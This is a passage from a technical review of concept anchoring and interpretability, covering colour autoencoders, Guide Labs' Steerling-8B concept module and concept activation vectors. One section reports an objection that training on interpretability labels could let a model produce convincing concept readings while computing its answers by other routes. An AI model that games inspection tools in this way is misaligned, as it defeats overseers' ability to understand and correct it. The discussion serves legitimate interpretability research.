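In the anchored model, the first dimension came to represent a contrast between red at the positive end and cyan at the negative end. Ablation therefore damages cyan as badly as red. Suppression ignores the negative end, so it spares cyan. It ruins red, damages orange and pink about half as much, and leaves lime, purple and grey intact. This apparent selectivity is not evidence that the dimension represents only red.

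Placement came first because it requires much less. The anchor term applies only to the few labelled colours, and it is satisfied once they reach *v*, whatever else uses the same dimension. Purity is a condition on all the other colours, and no term in the anchored design imposes it. The separation term pushes other colours away from red, but the farthest they can get is the opposite end of the red axis. Cyan (0, 1, 1) is also the colour most unlike red in the input, so a smooth encoder would naturally put it there. This still happened without the colour wheel, since ablation raised the error for cyan by 0.25.

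### Reserving the dimension

The first attempt to clear other colours from the red axis failed. In *Experiment 2.8*, Fraser and Wielopolski kept four latent dimensions and added only the anti-anchor term, which repels every colour from −*v*. Red settled in its assigned direction and no colours lay opposite it. But the colours pushed out of the negative half of the axis had moved into the positive half, which now held pinks, greys and greens. Ablating the axis raised the median error over all colours from 0.00001 to 0.044 and made most greys much too bright.

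In the next attempt, *Experiment 2.9*, they added a fifth latent dimension, an extra hidden layer on each side, and a penalty that kept dull colours out of the first two dimensions. The embedding looked like a thin sheet with the reds rising from it towards *v*. The median error after ablation was only 0.00014, and cyan was unaffected. They conclude that the smaller network lacked the capacity to satisfy all the constraints at once.

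They changed three things together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered, but counting dimensions shows that the fifth dimension was needed. If every colour except the reds has a first coordinate of zero in a four-dimensional space, those colours lie on an ordinary sphere, whose surface is two-dimensional. Colours vary in three ways, so a smooth encoder would have to give some different colours the same embedding. With five dimensions, the non-red colours can lie on a sphere with a three-dimensional surface, which is enough. As in the toy model, giving red a direction didn't require an extra dimension, but reserving a dimension for red left one fewer for the other colours.

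The final isolated design replaced the penalty on dull colours with the anti-subspace term, which needs no labels because it pushes every colour, including red, off the first dimension. Its weight starts high, which keeps the dimension empty early in training, then drops to almost zero while the anchor term pulls red back. Ablating the selected model raised the error for red to 0.343 and left cyan unchanged. A variant in *Experiment 2.10.1* omitted the anti-anchor term and also left cyan intact, as expected, because the anti-subspace term penalises both ends of the axis.

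Orange and pink still lose some accuracy in the isolated design, but the axis can still encode only the intended concept if that concept is closeness to pure red. Yellow and magenta are barely affected, although they contain as much of the red channel as pure red does. The axis therefore represents closeness to pure red rather than the amount of red light.

Fraser and Wielopolski also tried a concept that needs more than one direction. They confined vivid colours to two of four dimensions, without anchoring red, and let training arrange the hues within that plane. When they ablated both dimensions, the error rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for the four vivid colours they list and stayed at zero for black, grey and white.

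### Where 1/4 and 1/3 come from

The paper compares the errors for red with two "theoretical bounds", 1/4 for suppression and 1/3 for ablation. Both are expected values under an assumption about what the decoder does when red is gone.

For suppression, the reasoning is that pure red lies almost exactly along *v*, so almost nothing is left after the subtraction and the decoder has to fall back on its biases. If these happen to produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), each channel is off by 0.5 and the error is 0.25. A different grey gives a different error. If all three channels have the value *k*, the error is

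[ (1 − *k*)² + 2*k*² ] / 3

which is 0.28 for a dark grey with *k* = 0.09. That fits the anchored model, where red came out dark grey with an error of 0.284.

The smallest error that any grey can have is 0.222, at *k* = 1/3. Under suppression, the error was 0.213 in the isolated model and 0.169 in the model from *Experiment 2.10.1*. An output this close to red must have more red than the average of its green and blue, so suppression left a reddish tint in both models. In the isolated model, suppression leaves other colours alone but doesn't remove all of the red, although Fraser and Wielopolski describe it as removing red cleanly in a later forum post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*.

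The assumption is that ablation turns red into a random colour. If each output channel is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, the expected squared error is 1/3 per channel, and so is the average over the three. The error for a single output can be anywhere from 0 (red itself) to 1 (cyan), and *Experiment 2.10.1* recorded 0.385. Pure black also has an error of exactly 1/3, so a value near 1/3 doesn't show that the output was random. A trained network turns red into one particular colour, so testing the expectation would require averaging the error over many networks.

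The forum post goes further and presents the method as one of the few where geometry bounds the side effects of ablation in advance, but the geometric derivation covers only suppression. Suppression removes a piece of length *ẑ*·*v*, so if the decoder is roughly linear, the error should grow with the square of a colour's similarity to red. This prediction is fairly accurate. On Fraser and Wielopolski's measure of similarity, orange scores 2/3 and yellow 1/3, so their errors should be 0.44 and 0.11 of the error for red. In the anchored model they were 0.54 and 0.16. For ablation, Fraser and Wielopolski observed that the error followed the cube of the similarity and offered a tentative explanation afterwards.

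### Whether red is also stored elsewhere

None of these experiments tested whether information about red was confined to the first dimension. The decoder failed to rebuild red after the ablation, but it had learned to read red from that dimension, and nobody retrained it on the others. A new decoder trained on the remaining dimensions might rebuild red better.

The sphere makes containment partly automatic and partly impossible. An embedding of length 1 that lies exactly at *v* must be zero in every other coordinate, so pulling red to *v* also empties the rest of its embedding. But the squares of all the coordinates add up to 1, which means that in the four-dimensional model

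*ẑ*₁² = 1 − *ẑ*₂² − *ẑ*₃² − *ẑ*₄²

The other coordinates therefore determine the first one up to its sign, and they determine it completely in a model where no colour has a negative first coordinate. A linear probe can't compute these squares, but a nonlinear one can recognise red by checking that the other coordinates are all close to zero.

After ablation, the network rescales what is left of each embedding to length 1, which removes any difference in length before the embedding reaches the decoder. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that before this normalisation, the vectors for a deleted concept might be unusually short, which could show an attacker what the model used to represent. They leave open whether anyone could use this to restore the concept.

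### Variation between runs

The colour table describes the best of 60 models in each design. Fraser and Wielopolski discarded every model that another matched or beat on all three criteria (reconstruction, placement and selectivity), then chose the most selective of the rest. They measure selectivity as R², the share of the variation in error between colours that similarity to red explains. They square the similarity for suppression and cube it for ablation.

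| | Mean R² over 60 runs | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, anchored design | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Ablation, isolated design | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

The choice of model doesn't much affect the result for suppression, but it does for ablation, because in at least one run the damage had almost nothing to do with how red a colour was. The two rows also involve different networks as well as different ways of removing red, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. R² ignores the size of the errors, so an intervention that barely affected red could still score close to 1 if its tiny errors had the right pattern.

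Normalisation probably explains much of the variation. Suppose training leaves red at (0.998, 0.05, −0.03, 0.02), within 4 degrees of *v*. Ablation sets the first number to zero, and the network rescales the rest to (0, 0.81, −0.49, 0.32). If the three small numbers had the opposite signs, red would be equally close to *v*, but ablation would move it to the opposite side of the sphere. Errors too small to matter for placement therefore determine which colour replaces red. Fraser and Wielopolski also attribute the variation to the redistribution that normalisation causes, and suggest replacing the deleted part with a chosen constant. Fraser later reported on a Manifund funding page, *concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, that giving the network a definite target for deleted colours solved the problem.

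The method also needed careful tuning. The penalty weights change during training, and Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights that worked in any of their experiments. They adjusted the schedules by hand while watching how the embedding developed. For the three terms that place and isolate red, the schedule has ten settings, each a weight and the training step at which it applies. Tuning by hand is manageable for one concept in a network with a few hundred parameters, but they acknowledge that anchoring many concepts would add competing terms and could make training difficult.

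Colour is also a favourable case because the input has three dimensions and a known geometry, and nobody disputes which colour is pure red. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* acknowledges that this structure may make colour uniquely suited to the method, and that concepts in language are probably arranged less neatly and in more dimensions.

### Red in a small transformer

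In July 2026, Fraser began testing the method on transformers that learn to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". The four-layer network is 64 dimensions wide and has 216 colours in its vocabulary. Labels now apply to whole equations, so they indicate that something in the equation is red but not which word.

The first anchored transformer showed the same pattern as the autoencoders. Without repulsion, red moved to its assigned direction and all the other colours moved with it. Adding the anti-subspace term restored the separation. Pulling on only the first colour word worked even better, but this requires knowing where the concept is, which is usually unknown in ordinary text. Fraser therefore concentrated the loss on the positions in the equation already closest to *v*, and this identified the red word without a label for its position.

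In the final setup, less red colours were less aligned with the assigned direction, colours without red were nearly at right angles to it, and the network mixed colours about as accurately as before. Some of the tuning was unnecessary, since the anchor term worked with a fixed weight. The repulsion still needed a schedule, because a constant weight with the same total strength lost the gradation between more and less red colours.

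These results concern placement and, to some extent, purity. As of the latest Manifund report, Fraser had not tried to remove red from a transformer. A transformer has more ways around such a removal than an autoencoder, because everything an autoencoder's decoder receives passes through the one anchored layer. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* suggests that residual connections could carry red past the layer where it is removed, and that attention could retrieve it again from the position of the word "red" in the input.

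## Steerling-8B, a language model trained with 33,000 labelled concepts

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, applies its 33,732 labelled concepts after the last transformer layer, so no later layer can restore a concept that a user deletes there. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that the concepts still matched their labels fairly well after three stages of training. It is less clear how much of the model's computation depends on the concepts, because they enter only at the final step.

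### Making the concept library

Madsen and colleagues used an automated pipeline called Atlas to build the list of concepts from text. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small, an openly available language model, then wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, covering its topic, purpose and tone.

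This produced 14 million different tags, which they grouped by similarity into 80,000 clusters. They dropped 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral-Small name and describe the others, and merged near-duplicates. About 33,600 concepts remained, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". They also added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to AI alignment.

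A smaller annotator model, trained on 2.3 million of the chunks, labelled 11 billion chunks of the training text. Each label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which word. The labels are also noisy. On a scale where 3 means "moderately present" and 5 means central to the text, Mistral-Small rated the annotator's labels 2.94 on average, compared with 3.50 for the labels the annotator had learned from.

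### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names of 100 concepts with nine human raters. For each concept, they listed the words that were much more common in text chunks with that label than in other text. The raters saw only these lists, wrote their own name for each one and judged whether it formed a recognisable concept. They rated 55% recognisable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent.

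Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of these concepts, without knowing where each name came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, Atlas's names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The names of two related but different concepts averaged 2.72 and 2.08.

The names therefore describe the labelled text well, at least for this small sample. But the study did not involve Steerling-8B, so it doesn't show whether the model's slot for a concept matches the name.

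### The concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it fills in masked tokens, in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next one. At each position, the last transformer layer produces a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model scores each token *y* in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of *h* with a vector *W*ᵧ for that token. A higher score, or logit, makes the token more likely.

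Madsen and colleagues inserted a concept module before this step. It rewrites *h* as

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

*k̂* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ,  *û* = Σⱼ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ,  *ε* = *h* − *k̂* − *û*

The first part, *k̂*, is the sum of the labelled ("known") concepts. Each has a vector *K*ᵢ and an activation *k*ᵢ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from *h*. The second part has the same form but covers 101,196 "discovered" concepts that have no labels. The residual *ε* is whatever the two sums leave over. The last step is linear, so every token's score splits in the same way:

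score of *y* = *k̂*·*W*ᵧ + *û*·*W*ᵧ + *ε*·*W*ᵧ

Steerling-8B assigns each concept a slot, but the concept's vector *K*ᵢ is learned. No term in the loss ties any of these vectors to chosen coordinates, so their directions are not assigned.

The module's concepts are in superposition, because 134,928 vectors can't all be orthogonal in 4,096 dimensions. Changing one concept therefore also affects the scores of words that belong to others. Madsen and colleagues write that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector, but the vectors can be separate and known without being orthogonal.

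The discovered concepts share even fewer dimensions. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues store the vectors for these concepts as the product of two smaller matrices, which confines all 101,196 to a 256-dimensional subspace. In a smaller test model, removing this restriction raised the share of the score that passes through concepts from about 80% to about 90%.

### A worked split

Suppose *h* has only two dimensions and equals (3, 2). The slot for tenancy law has the vector (2, 1) and an activation of 0.9, and one discovered concept has the vector (1, 1) and an activation of 0.5. The vectors for the tokens "lease" and "cake" are (1, 1) and (1, −1).

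| Part | Vector | Score for "lease" | Score for "cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | (1.8, 0.9) | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Discovered concept | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Residual | (0.7, 0.6) | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 5.0 | 1.0 |

If a user sets the activation for tenancy law to zero and holds the other parts fixed, the score for "lease" falls by exactly 2.7, to 2.3.

But the split would be exact for any set of vectors, because the residual is defined as the remainder. If the vector for tenancy law were (0, 3) instead, its contribution would be (0, 2.7) and the residual would be (2.5, −1.2). The total would still be (3, 2), and "lease" would still get 2.7 from tenancy law, 1.0 from the discovered concept and 1.3 from the residual. Unless someone edits the concepts, *h̄* equals *h*, so the finished model gives the same output as it would without the module. One could split the scores of any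 ordinary language model this way, using arbitrary vectors. Evidence that a slot represents its concept therefore has to come from how Guide Labs trained the vectors and from tests of their effects.

### How training fills the slots

The loss has four terms with equal weights.

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | −log of the probability of the correct token, averaged over masked positions | predict the text from *h̄* |
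| Concept | cross-entropy between each chunk's label and 1 − Πₜ(1 − *k*ₜ) | match activations to labels |
| Reconstruction | average of \|*û* − (*h* − *k̂*\*)\|² | have the discovered concepts supply what the labelled ones leave out |
| Independence | ‖*Ψ*ᵀ*Φ*‖² / (*d*²(*N* − 1)) | reduce linear correlation between *û* and *k̂* |

In the concept term, *k*ₜ is the concept's activation at token *t*. If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. One strong activation is therefore enough to make the result high, and training determines which token has it.

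In the reconstruction term, *k̂*\* is the sum of the vectors for the chunk's labelled concepts. In the independence term, *Φ* and *Ψ* contain *k̂* and *û* at *N* masked positions after subtracting their averages, and *d* is 4,096. During pretraining, these two terms update only the discovered concepts. They discourage a second copy of a labelled concept among the discovered concepts, but they don't remove it from *h*.

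Two further training methods make the output depend on the concepts. One is dropout, which randomly deletes part of the residual so that the model can't rely on it. The other is teacher forcing, which replaces *k̂* with *k̂*\* so that the final step gets the true labels instead of the model's estimates. Madsen and colleagues always did this at first and later did it half the time.

Teacher forcing limits leakage, because true labels can't contain information that the model has added. It probably also explains why the vectors raise the scores of suitable words, even though no loss term directly requires this. If the vector for tenancy law appears whenever a passage has that label, the model can lower its loss by making the vector raise the scores of words like "lease". In a small-scale test, further reducing teacher forcing made the concept vectors match their labels less well.

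*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) presented an earlier design with no residual, so every prediction had to pass through known or discovered concepts. Madsen and colleagues later kept the residual because they found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, from about 36% to 31%.

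### The four interpretability metrics

Madsen and colleagues track four measures on text that the model hasn't trained on.

- Concept loss is the concept term from training, so lower is better. It tests whether the activations match the labels.
- Concept independence loss is the independence term, and lower is again better.
- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from the concepts, ignoring signs: (|*k̂*·*W*ᵧ| + |*û*·*W*ᵧ|) / (|*k̂*·*W*ᵧ| + |*û*·*W*ᵧ| + |*ε*·*W*ᵧ|). For "lease" in the example above, it is 3.7/5, or 74%.
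- Known concept alignment tests the vectors. Mistral-Small sees the tokens whose scores a concept's vector raises most and rates from 1 to 5 how well they fit the label.

Concept loss and alignment both test placement, concept loss for a slot's activation and alignment for its vector. Independence only partly tests containment, because it detects only linear correlation between the two groups of concepts. None of the four assesses purity.

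Steerling-8B's low concept loss, 0.002, is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because the loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk. The annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk, so a model that gave every concept the same probability, 8/33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model's release, gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts.

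Concept contribution was 87.6% after mid-training, with the remaining 12.4% from the residual. The metric combines known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from concepts that people chose. It can also be high when the concepts have no net effect. If the known concepts add 10 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 10 and the residual adds 1, the metric is 95%, even though the concepts cancel out and the total score is 1.

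Deleting the residual is a better test because it changes the model's output. In the release announcement, Guide Labs reports that the deletion had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two groups of concepts together therefore carry most of the information those tasks need, but this experiment doesn't show how much each group contributes either.

The discovered concepts could account for much of it. In the final design, up to 128 of them can be active at a position, compared with 32 known ones. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), they include British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. Their coherence scores, computed from the model's vectors, are mostly between 0.20 and 0.30, while those of the known concepts centre on 0.35 to 0.45.

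### How the metrics changed with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with the concept module, including both diffusion models and next-token prediction models. All four metrics improved with training compute in both types of model. Increasing model size mainly lowered the concept and independence losses, while adding training text mainly improved alignment.

They then fitted curves to the small diffusion models and extrapolated them to Steerling-8B. One set of curves used only total compute, while the other used model size and amount of text separately.

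| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and text | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 91.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Alignment (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The independence loss was better than the first set of curves predicted, which Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but more than twice what the second set predicted. The second set fitted the small models' independence losses more closely, explaining 94% of the variation compared with 75% for the first. The extrapolation is also long, because the small models span a 31-fold range of compute and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest of them.

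The independence loss is hard to interpret because it depends on the lengths of the vectors. By its formula, doubling both *k̂* and *û* multiplies the loss by 16 without making them any more correlated. A lower value in larger models could therefore mean better separation or just shorter vectors.

In 2025, Ismail and colleagues found that concept detection, measured by AUC, stayed flat across three model sizes, and that probes detected concepts better from the known-concept part than from what was left over. The probe result shows that the known-concept part is a good place to look for a concept, but it doesn't show that the concept is absent elsewhere, because a probe could do well on both parts.

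### The cost in performance

To measure how the module affects language-modelling loss, Madsen and colleagues compared small models with and without it. They conclude that it adds a small offset that stays the same at every scale. In their fits, though, loss fell slightly faster with compute when the module was included. For diffusion models, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.072 with the module and −0.053 without it. They attribute the difference to the smallest models, where the concept library takes up most of the parameters (about 89% in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B).

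Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.61 forecast from the small models. On average, it gave the correct token about 10% less probability than expected. The small models also had the module, so this gap doesn't measure the module's effect on loss. Measuring that effect at this size would require an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module.

The benchmark comparison uses other organisations' models instead. Guide Labs' summary of the work, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), lists each model's approximate training compute relative to Steerling-8B's.

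| Model | Relative compute | School mathematics (GSM8K, %) | Average of seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

The other models average 57.8%, about six points more than Steerling-8B. Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B as ahead of models with comparable compute. It does score higher than LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model, scores ten points higher than Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K. Without that benchmark, Steerling-8B averages 52.9%, LLaMA2 54.0% and DeepSeek 54.6%. The models differ in training data as well as design, so we can't tell from these scores how much the module itself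 lowers performance.

### Mid-training and post-training

Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then trained it in two more stages, which test whether the slots keep their concepts as the model learns other things. Mid-training added 150 billion tokens, with more mathematics and code. Post-training used example dialogues to teach the model to follow instructions.

| Metric | After pretraining | After mid-training | After post-training |
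|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Alignment (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept vectors matched their labels slightly better after each stage. In mid-training, Madsen and colleagues reduced teacher forcing to zero, so the slots kept their meanings even when the final step no longer received the true labels. They also raised the dropout rate on the residual from 0.1 to 0.3, which probably helped increase the concepts' share of the score.

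The independence loss had already risen sharply in the last third of pretraining. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to heavier masking and less teacher forcing. In mid-training, they masked less and added a penalty for correlation between the residual and the known concepts, and the loss fell by 19%. It then nearly doubled in post-training. They suggest this happened because instruction dialogues express concepts differently from ordinary text, but they didn't test that explanation. If *k̂* and *û* had both become about 17% longer, that alone would account for the increase.

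These results show that the slots survive further training with concept labels, but not what ordinary fine-tuning would do. Madsen and colleagues kept the concept loss in both stages, except during four short phases of mid-training. A developer who fine-tunes the model on unlabelled text would have no loss term to keep each slot tied to its concept.

### Steering

Steering tests whether a concept's vector causally affects the text the model generates. To steer towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues scale its vector *K* to length 1, multiply it by a chosen strength and add it to the hidden vectors in several transformer layers at masked positions. A language model then rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expresses the concept and for how well it reads.

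| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The pretrained model had not been trained with injected vectors, so its concept score of 1.072 is good evidence that the learned vectors have the effects their labels suggest. However, describing the concept in the prompt gave much better text and a higher harmonic mean. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) also found a trade-off in an earlier test on 100 concepts, where steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

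For about a third of the concepts, the slot's activation stayed near zero however strongly Madsen and colleagues injected its vector. This can happen because a slot has two separate parts: a small network that detects the concept in *h* and computes the activation, and *K*, which determines how the concept affects the output. Pretraining doesn't require the network to detect the concept when *K* is added to *h*.

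Madsen and colleagues therefore added two losses during the four short phases of mid-training. One rewards the model for activating a concept's slot when its vector is injected, and the other rewards it for giving more probability to words typical of the concept. In a test, adding these phases to a short mid-training run raised the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, while quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139. Most of the gain in the concept score over the pretrained model therefore came from other parts of mid-training.

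Subtracting a concept's vector to suppress the concept also raises the scores of tokens that the vector lowers, much as deleting the red axis in the colour autoencoder also damaged cyan. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now apply the subtraction only to tokens whose scores the vector raises.

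Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that, in a safety test, suppressing concepts and copying the activations of a refusal cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%.

### What the exact split leaves out

The forum post *Steerling-8B*, a response to the release, objects that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. It calls this training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of the tool used to inspect it. A model trained this way could learn to produce the right readings while computing its answers in some other way.

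The known concepts have a causal effect at the final step. Changing an activation while holding the other parts fixed changes the score by exactly the amount the split gives. The steering results also show that many of the vectors affect the text in the way their labels suggest.

The objection is much stronger for the transformer layers below the module, because the module computes its activations from *h* after those layers have run. Suppose the model is completing "The tenant signed the". It could produce "lease" by identifying the topic as tenancy law or by copying the word from earlier in the prompt. If both routes lead to the same *h*, the activations and the split are also the same, so tenancy law contributes 2.7 to the score in both cases, even if the model never used the concept to choose the word.

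The concept module also doesn't control how information moves between positions. When the model processes a later token, its attention layers use vectors from inside the transformer at earlier positions, not the module's output. If a user deletes the tenancy law concept in the module, the model may write different words, but the transformer can still represent the prompt as being about tenancy law and use that information.

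Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers specific attributions, not every neuron or attention head, and that a slot labelled "sports" could carry information about gender. The split would then be numerically correct, but the slot's label would be incomplete. Mid-training may have made such leakage more likely, because it ended the use of true labels at the final step and deleted more of the residual, which favours moving useful information into the slots. Moving information this way would raise concept contribution, so an increase in this metric could come from either leakage or better use of the named concepts.

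## Finding a named concept in a trained network from labelled examples

Developers train most networks without assigning directions or slots to concepts, so finding where a network represents a concept such as stripes requires a search after training. The usual method is to collect labelled examples and compute a vector from the network's activations, the internal values it produces for those examples. But the vector that best detects a concept can differ greatly from the direction in which the concept shifts the activations.

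### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a popular method for finding a named concept in a trained network. To find stripes in an image classifier, a user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The user then trains a linear probe on those activations to tell the two sets apart. The probe's weights form the concept activation vector, or CAV, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets. Some of the paper's experiments needed only 30 photographs of a concept.

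Kim and colleagues use the CAV to test whether a concept influences the network's prediction of a class, such as zebra. For each zebra image, they calculate whether the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly along the CAV. The TCAV (testing with CAVs) score is the share of zebra images for which the zebra score would rise. A TCAV score near 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent influence.

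Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the test, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and reject the result unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5. This reduces the risk of accepting a chance result, but a vector that points in the same wrong direction every time can still pass.

### The detecting direction and the writing direction

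Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations for an image are

*s*(1, 0) + *t*(1, 1)

Here *s* is 1 if the image contains stripes and 0 if it doesn't, and *t*, which is 0 or 2, is a distractor, meaning a signal unrelated to the concept, such as brightness. The network adds (1, 0) when stripes are present, so (1, 0) is the writing direction of stripes.

| Stripes | Brightness | Activations | Inner product with (1, 0) | Inner product with (1, −1) |
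|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |

The writing direction is a poor detector, because a bright image without stripes scores higher on it than a dark image with stripes. The vector (1, −1) detects stripes perfectly because it is perpendicular to the brightness direction, (1, 1), so brightness doesn't affect the score. A classifier that maximizes the gap between images with and without stripes will find this vector, which is 45 degrees from the writing direction.

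The difference between the class means recovers the true direction. The mean is (2, 1) for images with stripes and (1, 1) for images without, so the difference is (1, 0). Brightness has the same mean in both groups, so it cancels.

Using the detector to change the concept has side effects. Adding (1, −1) to the activations of a dark image without stripes is equivalent to raising *s* by 2 and lowering *t* by 1. TCAV scores can be misleading for the same reason. If a class's score depends only on the second unit and rises with it, stripes have no effect on the class. But moving along (1, −1) always lowers the class's score, so the TCAV score is 0, which wrongly suggests that stripes count against the class. Repeating the test with new random images won't reveal the mistake.

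The angle between the best detector and the true direction depends on what else varies in the layer. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, derived the best detector when each unit also has its own random noise. If the distractor varies with a standard deviation of 1 along its direction and the noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, the best detector is proportional to (1, −1/(1 + 2*σ*²)). The angle is 45 degrees without noise, 34 degrees when *σ* is 0.5, and 18 degrees when *σ* is 1.

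The scale of the units matters too. If we multiply one unit's activations by 1,000, the difference of means grows 1,000-fold in that coordinate, but the weight that logistic regression learns for it shrinks 1,000-fold. More generally, applying an invertible map *M* to a representation turns a writing direction *v* into *Mv* and a detector *w* into (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*. These two changes are the same if *M* is a rotation, but not in general. In a whitened layer, a least-squares classifier points in the same direction as the difference of means, so concept whitening largely avoids this mismatch.

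### Correlated concepts

The difference of means works in this example only because stripes and brightness are unrelated. Suppose three quarters of the striped images are bright, but one quarter of the others. The averages for the two groups are then (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and their difference is (2, 1), which is 27 degrees from the true direction. In general, if the average of *t* is higher by *δ* among the striped images, the difference of means is (1 + *δ*, *δ*).

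The detector (1, −1) still works because it ignores brightness. But if the units are also noisy, brightness becomes useful evidence that an image has stripes, so a trained classifier will cancel less of it.

One remedy is to choose examples so that the striped and unstriped images are equally bright, but this requires knowing that brightness matters. Another is to compare each image with an edited copy that differs only in its stripes. The difference between their activations is then exactly (1, 0), however strong the correlation in the original images. If every striped image is bright and every unstriped image is dark, the activations are always (3, 2) or (0, 0), and no method can separate the two concepts from these examples alone.

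### Measuring the gap in image classifiers

Pahde and colleagues used edited pairs of images to find the true direction of a concept in trained image classifiers. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a set of 25,331 skin lesion photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand x-rays from one age group in a set of 12,611. They also generated cartoon birds of ten species, each defined by a single body part.

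In VGG16, an older image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the CAV from a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) in all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. As expected, the CAV better separated images with the concept from those without it.

The birds can be used to check TCAV. A network can identify each species only by its defining part, so the score for that part should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and the more recent EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while CAVs from classifiers understated the part's influence. In ResNet-18, the scores from every method were that far from 0.5.

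Pahde and colleagues then tried to make networks ignore the timestamp and the brightening, which the networks had learned as shortcuts. They fine-tuned each network with a penalty on how much its output changes when the activations move along the chosen vector. The table shows accuracy on test images that all contain the timestamp or the brightening. "Best CAV" is the best result from four kinds of linear classifier.

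| Network | Timestamp: uncorrected | Best CAV | Difference of means | Brightness: uncorrected | Best CAV | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet-50 | 51% | 69% | 71% | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 67% | 72% | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Vision Transformer | 67% | 72% | 73% | 38% | 62% | 61% |

For timestamps, the difference of means led by 32 points in VGG16, but in the other three networks it led by at most five points and was once slightly worse. For sticking plasters, which occur naturally in the skin photographs, the choice of vector changed accuracy by at most a few points, probably because the networks relied on the plasters much less.

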